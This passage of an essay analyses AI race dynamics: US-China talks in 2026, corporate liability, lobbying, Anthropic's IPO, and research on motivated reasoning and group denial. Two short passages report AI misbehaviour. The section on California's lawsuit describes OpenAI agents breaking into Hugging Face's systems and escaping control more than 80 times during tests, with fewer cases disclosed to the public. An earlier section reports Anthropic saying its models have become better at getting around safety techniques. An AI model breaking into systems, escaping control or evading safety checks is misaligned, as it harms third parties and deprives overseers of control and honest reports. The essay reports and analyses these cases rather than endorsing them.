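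A large lead could provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while they still could.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American approach raises the risk of conflict and disrupts progress towards common safety rules. A commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute, shows how the belief in a race reinforces itself. Before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its r1 model, the United States seemed comfortably ahead. Advocates of racing took the release as proof that China could match the best American models and concluded that America had to race harder. Chinese planners can conclude from the American response that China must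 race harder too.

In the assurance game in RAND's model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, so a false belief on either side can start a race. In the prisoner's dilemma, the countries race even if they understand each other perfectly. Talk of a race can therefore be partly self-fulfilling, but changing the language used in Washington would not be enough to stop companies that have their own commercial reasons to build advanced AI.

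### What China says and does

Chinese leaders acknowledge that AI poses risks. In September 2026 the minister of state security published an essay listing six principal risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime, as Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. A government that fears for its own survival has a selfish reason to want AI under control. An expert in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, published in Global Times, argues that no winner of the race can escape AI's risks and that only cooperation offers a way forward.

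Beijing nevertheless rejected the American calls to slow down, and it appears to be trying to catch up. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Giving models away makes sense for a country that is behind and wants customers and influence, but it would be a strange policy for one that expects to win by keeping the best model to itself.

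This evidence counts against the second premise as it is usually put. It suggests that China's government worries about AI and will not accept being permanently in second place, but not that it would never slow down. It is weak evidence that China would agree to slow down on equal terms, because a government can endorse cooperation without acting on it. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, urged the United States to test China's willingness by raising loss of control and the speed of development directly. It did not expect a treaty, but thought it would be more foolish not to try.

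### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Even two governments that wanted to slow down would each need a way to verify that the other was keeping their agreement. During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missile silos in satellite photographs. Missiles also take time to build, and testing one means launching it where others can see.

An agreement between states to limit advanced AI would be hard to verify. An AI model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes and store anywhere. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one serving customers. An agreement would need to limit capability, which depends partly on methods that exist only in code and in researchers' heads. Inspectors with enough access to examine those methods would learn commercial and military secrets, and might steal the model. Disagreement over inspection also helped defeat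 the 1946 plan for international control of nuclear energy.

States could verify a limit on computing power more easily than a limit on capability, because training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips, which few companies can make, and enough electricity to be conspicuous. But a fixed limit would weaken over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, then after three years the limit would allow models as capable as those that a limit eight times higher would have allowed at the start.

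Imperfect inspection can still be useful. In the repeated version of RAND's game, inspectors only have to find cheating before the cheater is likely to have won the race. They have less time as AGI gets closer. If the chance of reaching AGI is 10 percent per round, an agreement can survive cheating that stays hidden for five rounds, but at 30 percent it can survive only one hidden round. This is a reason to build the inspection system early, before either side is willing to accept limits.

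### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Just before the Washington summit, Trump ruled out new AI guardrails. *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes him as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is", which he said was China's position too. In China's warmer account of the talks, reported by Stan (2026) in *'Always under human control'*, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse.

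The White House announced that the summit had produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. The summit also produced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

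The US government was quick to limit the scope of its superintelligence dialogue with China. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down appeals for closer cooperation.

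In a more ambitious speech in November, covered by *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. This would be valuable and require little trust, because each country is safer if the other tests its models well.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without going into what it means. The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). Yet Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety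 cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

China's official account is even less substantial. In the state news agency Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate more about AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. The only new agreement in the report is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

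In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes the most specific commitment, that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. Each government probably wants this for its own forces anyway, which makes the promise easier to believe. But compliance would be very hard to check, and the promise does nothing to slow AI development.

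None of these undertakings is a treaty, and none of the published accounts describes a limit on development, an inspection or a penalty. The measure with legal force that week was aimed at China. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left open. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

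By early December, the two countries had a forum, an agreed channel for emergencies and a spoken principle about weapons. The channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but neither government would learn from it what the other is building. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where unresolved issues include tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. They could also settle what counts as an AI incident, which would not weaken either country's position in the race.

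## Profit, lobbying and liability

Rivals give an AI company a reason to hurry, but a company with no rivals would still take too much risk. It would keep much of the profit from a new model, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a disaster.

Suppose a company with no rivals can release a model that is worth $10 billion to it but has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The company is worth $1 trillion and can lose no more than that, because its shareholders are not personally liable for its debts. Its expected loss is 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so it just breaks even. Society's expected loss is 1 percent of $5 trillion, or $50 billion. The company would release the model if it were worth slightly more than $10 billion to it, but the model would have to be worth $50 billion to everyone together, including customers, to justify the risk.

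| Damage if the 1 percent chance comes up | Company's expected loss | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $5 trillion | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| $50 trillion | $10 billion | $500 billion |

Once the damage exceeds what the company is worth, the prospect of an even worse disaster does not make the company more careful. The company also spends too little on safeguards. A safeguard that halved the chance of the $5 trillion disaster would save society $25 billion on average but the company only $5 billion, so the company would not pay $15 billion for it. A company worth $100 billion would be even less cautious, because its expected loss from the same release would be only $1 billion.

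Ending a race solves only part of the problem. In Gan's model, companies that were not racing each other still took twice the risk they would have taken under a common rule.

### Customers, courts and regulators

In most industries, customers avoid dangerous products, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators set minimum standards. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that all these pressures are weaker in AI. They asked why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make drug companies bear much of the cost of their failures.

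Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, and learning from failures is a bad method if the first serious one may be irreversible. Companies now publish far more test results than they did in 2019, and Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators internal access, but the tests may be getting less reliable. Anthropic has told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". Even a well-informed customer has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to harm strangers.

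Courts are a weak restraint when harm is spread over many people, can't be traced to one company, or is too large for a company or its insurer to cover. Askell and colleagues noted that companies may give too little weight to catastrophic risks if they can lose no more than they are able to pay. Compulsory insurance would be the natural remedy. In the example above, the premium for full cover would be about $50 billion, so the company would have to take the whole risk into account. However, Anthropic warned in its 2026 prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares, that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

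Regulation has changed the most since 2019, when hardly any rules had been written for AI and Askell and colleagues worried that regulators would lack technical knowledge, move too slowly, or drive companies abroad. California and New York have since passed laws on frontier AI. The federal government has relied more on promises. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation.

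If AI improves in sudden leaps, a company could gain a huge advantage before customers or courts had time to react. Askell and colleagues therefore expected that rules applied before a release would work better than penalties afterwards.

They did not think competition was always bad for safety, though. A company that could keep out every rival would have less reason to please customers who care about safety, because those customers would have no other company to buy from. To study the worst case, they assumed that companies care only about profit. They did not believe this, and warned that treating companies this way could help make it true.

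### What investors reward

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on November 19, 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion and was briefly worth more than $2 trillion that day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It was worth $1.5 trillion when trading began, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026).

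*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted about 94 of its prospectus's roughly 300 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have to disclose risks before they sell shares, and doing so helps protect them if investors sue later. Even so, this warning to investors is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic is simply in denial.

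It is less surprising that people bought the shares anyway. Someone who paid $83 for a share can lose only $83. The risk of human extinction gives investors no reason to prefer a bank deposit to the share, because extinction would make both worthless. The risk cancels out, as it did in Tan's model of two developers who would suffer equally. A share price may therefore hardly respond to a danger that threatens everyone, though it should fall when a danger threatens only the company.

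By contrast, a pension fund that owns part of almost every large company would lose far more on its other shares than on Anthropic's if an AI disaster damaged the economy without destroying it. The fund therefore has a financial reason to want Anthropic to be careful, but it would have to persuade many other shareholders to press for caution, and each of them could leave the work to someone else.

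Anthropic acknowledged in its IPO prospectus that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) also reports $750 billion in computing commitments. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand.

Fixed payments like these make slowing down more expensive. Suppose a company has revenue of $50 billion a year and owes $45 billion in payments, leaving a profit of $5 billion. If a slowdown cuts its revenue by 20 percent, to $40 billion, and its payments stay the same, it loses $5 billion a year. The contracts a company signs to keep up with its rivals can give it a reason to oppose a slowdown, even one that binds those rivals too.

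Staff also have money at stake. They could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day, according to Dina (2026) in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*. This could make them more or less willing to object, because cash makes it easier to resign in protest, while the shares they keep give them a reason to want the price to rise.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests this could lead some investors to value the shares less. The duty gives directors room to turn down profit for the sake of safety, but they must still choose to do so.

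OpenAI, whose main business is also a public benefit corporation, postponed its own share offering. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in September that this would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public, given everything happening with safety, and that OpenAI had to be able to take decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. This suggests that he expects public investors to make caution harder, though he had other reasons to wait. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay, partly because of how SpaceX's shares had fared (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, from private investors, who will also want a return.

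### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

Safety rules impose large costs on a few companies and bring small benefits to many people. If a law cost five companies $2 billion each and saved 300 million people $100 each, its benefits would total $30 billion and its costs $10 billion. A campaign that raised the chance of defeating it by 5 percentage points would be worth $100 million to each company and would cost each member of the public $5 on average. The companies therefore have good reason to hire lobbyists, but hardly anyone else has reason to read the bill. This is Olson's free-rider problem again, and it is worse when some of the beneficiaries are not yet born.

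AI companies have spent more on lobbying as the prospect of regulation has grown. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures summarised in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. If the comparison is with the first half of 2025, each spent a little over $1 million in that period. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

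Much more money has gone into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in contributions from AI developers and a few wealthy individuals before the 2026 midterms. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Although this is a lot for American politics, Anthropic's computing commitments alone are about 4,000 times as large.

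The donors disagree about regulation. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

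The most expensive fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

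Leading the Future also wants a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws, known as federal preemption. In November 2025, some members of Congress tried to add a preemption clause to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to oppose it, arguing that states must be free to protect their residents from AI's risks (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

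Preemption can serve safety if a strict federal law replaces the state rules. Such a law would address the collective-action problem by binding every American developer equally, and it would spare companies the cost of following dozens of different laws. The danger is that Congress will remove the state rules and put little or nothing in their place. A company that wants joint restraint should therefore ask for federal safeguards before preemption, or at least in the same bill.

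The AI industry's political spending achieved little in November. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that, by then, the industry's super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

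These results suggest that the side with more money doesn't always win. Once voters care about an issue, a candidate may lose more votes by accepting an industry's support than the money can win. But lobbyists usually have more influence over details that few voters follow, such as who counts as a frontier developer or when a company has to report an incident. Voters angry about data centres and electricity bills can also punish politicians without getting them to limit dangerous models.

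### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit will test whether the law can make a developer pay for endangering people who never bought its product.

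Bonta argues that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices. His complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, but told the public about only 27 of these cases. He also argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance, which in law means that its conduct interferes with rights the public shares.

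The nuisance claim matters most for catastrophic risk. The July break-in did limited damage, so compensation would be small even if the conduct was very dangerous. A judge who accepts the nuisance claim could order OpenAI to change its practices before anything worse happens, regardless of how much OpenAI could pay after a disaster.

The fines could be trivial or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted a violation by each defendant for every person reached by a misleading statement, 10 million people would bring the total to $50 billion.

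Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. If courts always ordered this, a company would gain nothing from a reckless release, however much harm it caused. But a company that expects to be caught only one time in five would still keep 80 percent of the profit on average.

OpenAI replied that California's suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. It also pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The complaint about being singled out has some merit, because penalizing one company may send its customers to an equally careless rival. But if courts excused whatever the whole industry does, companies could lower their legal duties by all becoming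 less careful. A ruling against OpenAI would also show its rivals that they could be held liable too.

The Florida Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June, goes further by seeking to hold Altman personally liable. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims for negligence and for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took care. No executive could cover the full cost of a catastrophe, but personal liability would put some of it on someone who makes the decisions and who could not avoid it by letting the company go bankrupt.

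### Reasons for a profitable company to be careful

Executives and employees would suffer in a global catastrophe like everyone else. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Anyone who believes that estimate must also believe that they are in danger themselves.

Self-preservation is a weak restraint when each decision adds only a little risk. Suppose a founder owns $10 billion of shares and would give up $1 billion to avoid certain death. A release that raises the shares' value by 1 percent gains the founder $100 million. If it also adds a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone, the founder's expected loss is $1 million. The expected loss for the whole world is $8 trillion, even if each life is valued at just $1 million. The founder would hold back for selfish reasons only if the release added a risk of about 10 percent or more.

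Amodei (2026) argues more hopefully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that safety can be good for business. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company that develops a good safety practice attracts recruits and customers, and its rivals copy the practice to avoid losing them. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

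This should work best for practices that outsiders can see and that cost little to copy. It should also work better through recruits than through customers. A bank that buys an AI model wants it to be reliable for the bank, but a talented researcher may care about its effect on the world, and companies compete hard for such researchers. Giving outside evaluators access may be an example. Anthropic committed to it in September, and within weeks the White House accord called for something similar across the industry, although the July break-in and government pressure probably mattered too.

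The Race to the Top is much less likely to work for a slowdown than for a testing method, because a company can copy a testing method and stay in the race but may fall out of it if it copies a long pause. In February, Anthropic itself dropped its promise to pause alone. Amodei admits that commercial competition can also drive safety down, and that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, whose lead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His evidence is mostly his own experience, and nobody has measured whether the safety gains outweigh the extra speed.

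### Whether restraint protects the leaders

Critics suspect that leading companies ask for rules because the rules would hurt their competitors more than themselves. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. If every developer had to pay $50 million a year for audits, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that takes in $100 million.

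A joint slowdown also raises suspicion because it resembles a cartel. If the leading companies agreed to release better models less often, they could spend less on computing power and face less pressure to cut prices. Askell and colleagues point out that competition law exists to prevent agreements that benefit companies at their customers' expense. Companies in a price war, for example, would all gain from cooperating, but their customers would lose the lower prices.

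A law can protect both the public and the company that asked for it, so a selfish motive does not make a rule bad. The rule's details matter more than the motive. A rule that covers only highly capable systems exempts most start-ups, and a limit on how fast the most advanced systems are developed restricts the leading company first. An expensive licence for every developer would be much more suspicious, as would a slowdown in which companies set and enforced their own limits.

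### Do companies lobby for the restraint they say they want?

Economists often infer what people want from their choices rather than their statements, an approach called revealed preference. This partly answers the problem in the first section, that an executive can promise to stop "if everyone did" without giving anything up. A company that only competition keeps from stopping should spend money and political influence to get a law that binds all its rivals, while one that wants to keep going for the profit should oppose that law or support only a voluntary version.

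By this test, Anthropic does fairly well. In November, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave an associated non-profit millions more, on condition that none of it be spent on elections. But Anthropic has also committed to enormous spending on computing power while asking for a slowdown. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, so his support for pacing does not show that he would accept a stricter agreement.

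OpenAI's record is mixed. Altman said in September that the leading companies might be close to a pact to slow down, and after the California suit the company promised to help advance safety standards for the whole industry. Meanwhile, its president, Brockman, was helping to fund the main campaign for light regulation. His gifts are his own and the campaign has other donors, so they do not prove what OpenAI wants, but they make it harder to believe that only its rivals stand in the way of restraint. The investors Andreessen and Horowitz back the same campaign, perhaps to protect their profits, or perhaps because they sincerely think the danger is small.

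Lobbying totals are much less informative. Meta could have spent its $5.9 million arguing for either side of a bill, or on issues unrelated to AI safety. Signing the White House accord is also weak evidence that a company wants restraint, because a company that doesn't want it can still support a promise that nobody enforces.

A company that sincerely wants regulation may still spend little on lobbying for it. If a law would protect every company, each can leave the lobbying to the others. A sincere company might also oppose a particular bill because it covers only one state or leaves out foreign rivals. A vote in Congress on limiting the pace of AI development at every American frontier company would give much clearer evidence of sincerity, because each company would have to support or oppose the same text, knowing that it might become law.

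## Motivated reasoning and shared denial

A company may also oppose a law on the pace of AI because its managers sincerely think the danger is small. But people's sincere beliefs can depend on what they stand to lose by holding them. In motivated reasoning, people reach a conclusion partly because they want it to be true, while believing that they are following the evidence. This can lead them to deny evidence that would be damaging or painful to accept.

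### An engineer with valuable shares

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI developer owns $5 million of its shares and thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that its next model will cause a catastrophe. She gives good reasons for this estimate: the last model passed its tests, its failures did little damage, and the company has tightened its controls since. Is she in denial?

If an employee of an AI company owns shares in it and gives a low estimate of the risk, we can't tell from those two facts whether her reasoning is motivated. If she would have reached the same estimate without the shares, she honestly disagrees with people who are more worried. If she has been too busy to read the worrying test results, the problem is inattention, and a colleague could solve it by giving her the results. If she privately puts the risk at 10 percent but tells journalists it is negligible, she is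 deceiving other people rather than herself. A company that organises this kind of deception is manufacturing doubt, as the lead industry did about leaded petrol.

Her reasoning is motivated if the shares changed her estimate, for example because she looked for faults in every alarming result and accepted every reassuring one. She might still be right. She is in denial only if she also rejects evidence that an impartial person would accept, so whether she is in denial depends on the strength of the evidence as well as her motives.

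Nobody can observe what she would have believed without the shares. Psychologists get around this problem by randomly giving similar people different stakes and comparing what they come to believe.

### How wishes steer the search for reasons

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed dozens of experiments and concluded that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and adopt the conclusion only if they succeed. Their wishes affect which memories they search for and which rules of evidence they apply. They don't notice that they would have found different reasons if they had wanted a different answer, so they feel objective.

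In one experiment, participants saw a man answer every question correctly in a history quiz. Those who expected to play with him as a partner rated his knowledge more highly than those who expected to play against him. His future opponents also thought luck mattered more in the quiz and expected the average student to do better. But even they rated him above average, because his perfect score was hard to explain away.

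Many studies of this kind cannot tell whether people doubt a claim because they want it to be false or because of what they already believed. Smokers who doubt a report on the dangers of smoking, for example, may have thought smoking fairly safe before they read it. Kunda tried to rule out this second explanation with an article that said caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, who presumably started with the same beliefs about caffeine but had nothing to fear from the article, consumption made no difference to how convincing they found it. It made no difference among women either when the article described the risk as minor.

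We would therefore expect the engineer to have good reasons whether or not her shares had influenced her. Her expertise may not protect her from that influence. Kunda suspected that people facing serious consequences for a mistake sometimes put their extra effort into justifying the belief they prefer, though nobody had seriously tested this by 1990.

Strong evidence does influence people, even when they dislike its conclusion. In a well-known experiment on the death penalty, supporters and opponents both moved towards a study's conclusion after reading it. They moved back towards their original views only after also reading criticisms of the study, which gave those who disliked the result a reason to dismiss it. Critics can find something wrong with almost any study of AI risk, which makes motivated reasoning easy both for people who expect safety and for people who expect disaster.

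### Learning which side you are on

Experiments on bargaining give the clearest evidence that having a stake changes how people read. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes the best-known one. Participants read 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One participant then played the motorcyclist and another the driver, and they had 30 minutes to settle, with each $10,000 worth $1 in real money. If they failed, the driver owed the motorcyclist $30,560, the award a real judge had chosen, and each paid $25,000 in legal fees. Before bargaining, they guessed the judge's award, which they had not been told, and earned a bonus if they came within $5,000 of it.

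Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer reported in 1995 that 28 percent of pairs failed to settle when participants learned their roles before reading the testimony, compared with 6 percent when they learned them after reading it and making their guess. Both groups had the same pages and the same reward for accuracy.

The real effect is probably smaller. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles first, but the difference was much smaller than in 1995. A statistical analysis that combined the new results with the old ones favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, partly because the drop in settlements was entirely explained by how people weighed the legal arguments, as the original explanation predicts.

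Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a remedy for the bias on 49 pairs of business students, who knew their roles before reading the case. Without the remedy, 9 of 26 pairs failed to settle. When both students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, only 1 of 23 pairs failed, and the average gap between their guesses of the judge's award fell from about $21,800 to $4,700. The instructions also told these students that people tend to overlook such weaknesses, so some may just have been trying to please the researchers. But a warning alone had not worked in earlier experiments. People who had heard about the bias expected their opponent to show it but thought they were immune themselves.

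Experience doesn't seem to remove this bias either. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a similar bias among teachers' unions and school boards negotiating in Pennsylvania. In a laboratory game reported in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), the more biased the negotiators were about what was fair, the longer their costly strikes lasted.

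This kind of bias could wreck an agreement to slow down AI even if everyone accepted the danger. A leading developer may sincerely think it fair for all companies to slow by the same proportion, which would keep it in front, while one that is behind may sincerely think the leader should stop until others catch up. The United States and China could disagree in the same way. Asking each party to write down the weaknesses of its own proposal before talks begin would take almost no effort.

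### Choosing not to look

People can also protect a belief by avoiding evidence. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) count this as active avoidance only if someone knows the information exists and would decline it even if it took no time or money to obtain. An engineer who doesn't read test results only because she is too busy does not meet this definition.

In one study, researchers offered people test results for two herpes viruses. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for the first virus, and 16 percent did so for the second, which most participants thought more serious. In another experiment, smokers and nonsmokers listened to speeches masked by static, which they could clear by pressing a button. Smokers pressed it more eagerly when the speaker denied that smoking caused cancer than when the speaker affirmed it, and nonsmokers did the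 reverse.

But most people who miss useful information are not avoiding it on purpose. Among people at high risk of HIV who had taken a test, 18 percent did not return for the result, and 23 percent of those said they were afraid of it. By their own account, fear kept away only about 4 percent of those tested. Others may have been afraid without admitting it, but it would still be a mistake to treat every unread safety report as a case of denial.

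### How denial can spread through a group

The engineer could find it harder to face bad news if her colleagues deny it. The economist Roland Bénabou models how this happens in *Groupthink* (2013). The members of a group work on a joint project and all see the same signal about whether the project is good or bad. Each then chooses, not necessarily consciously, whether to face the signal or suppress it. Facing it leads to better decisions, but suppressing it lets a member keep hoping. Bénabou counts that hope as a real benefit because people feel hope or dread about the future long before it arrives.

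Suppose five colleagues share a project that has an 80 percent chance of being good. Each person who works on it adds 2 to everyone's final payoff, including their own, if the project is good, and subtracts 2 if it is bad. Working costs the worker 1. While the colleagues wait for the outcome, they feel a quarter of the final payoff they expect, as hope or dread.

Now all five see a signal that the project is bad. A member who accepts it stops working. A member who suppresses it keeps working and expects a payoff of 10, because they think the project is good and everyone else is working too.

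If the other four members accept the signal and stop, a member who does the same gets 0. A member who suppresses the signal loses 1 by doing the work and 2 when the project fails, but gains 2.5 from hope in the meantime. That totals −0.5, so accepting the signal is better.

If the other four suppress the signal and carry on, everyone loses 8 whatever the fifth member does. A member who faces the truth loses that 8 and also suffers dread of 2, for a total of −10. A member who suppresses the signal loses 1 by doing so and another 10 besides, but gains the same 2.5 from hope, for a total of −8.5, so denial is now the better choice.

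| | Member faces the signal | Member suppresses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Other four face it** | 0 | −0.5 |
| **Other four suppress it** | −10 | −8.5 |

This has the structure of an assurance game, except that the players choose beliefs. It is an equilibrium for everyone to face the truth and also for everyone to deny it, but denial leaves each person 8.5 worse off. Denial can spread without pressure or imitation, because each person who carries on makes the truth more painful for the others. If carrying on helped the others even when the news was bad, as optimism often does in a sports team, one person's denial would make the truth easier for the rest to bear and would not spread.

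Members may suppress the signal even if they know that they tend to forget bad news. They then give a memory of good news only its original 80 percent chance of being right, so their hope is worth 1.5 instead of 2.5. Suppressing the signal gives −9.5, which is still better than −10.

A worse disaster does not necessarily end the members' denial. If a bad project did ten times as much damage, naive members would still prefer denial by exactly 1.5, because the extra dread of facing the truth would cancel the extra damage done by their own work. Members who allow for their own forgetfulness would stop denying once the damage more than doubled. Bénabou finds that worse news can end shared denial or cause it, depending on the numbers.

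### Why competition makes the truth less useful

An accurate belief is worth less to someone who can do less to change the outcome. In this example, it saves a member 3 by sparing him the cost of working and the harm his own work does to him. If the project instead has fifty members, each with a tenth of the effect and a tenth of the cost, an accurate belief saves only 0.3, while denial still brings hope worth 2.5. A member would then suppress the signal even if the other forty-nine faced it, so facing the truth is no longer an equilibrium.

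A developer that expects its rivals to build a dangerous system anyway is in much the same position. In Tan's model, the danger no longer deters a developer that expects this. In Bénabou's model, the developer would also have much less reason to recognize the danger. An enforceable agreement could therefore make people more willing to believe the evidence and more able to act on it. This is a model's prediction, and nobody has tested it on AI companies.

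But people who feel powerless can find relief without denying the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, told The New York Times in 2023 that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He was publicly warning about the danger at the time.

Inside a company, a manager's mistake can put employees out of work, while one employee's mistake does the manager little harm. Bénabou shows that employees therefore tend to adopt the manager's realism or denial. He also shows that groups in denial do not want to hear from anyone who reminds them of the bad news, which is one reason companies ignore warnings from their own staff.

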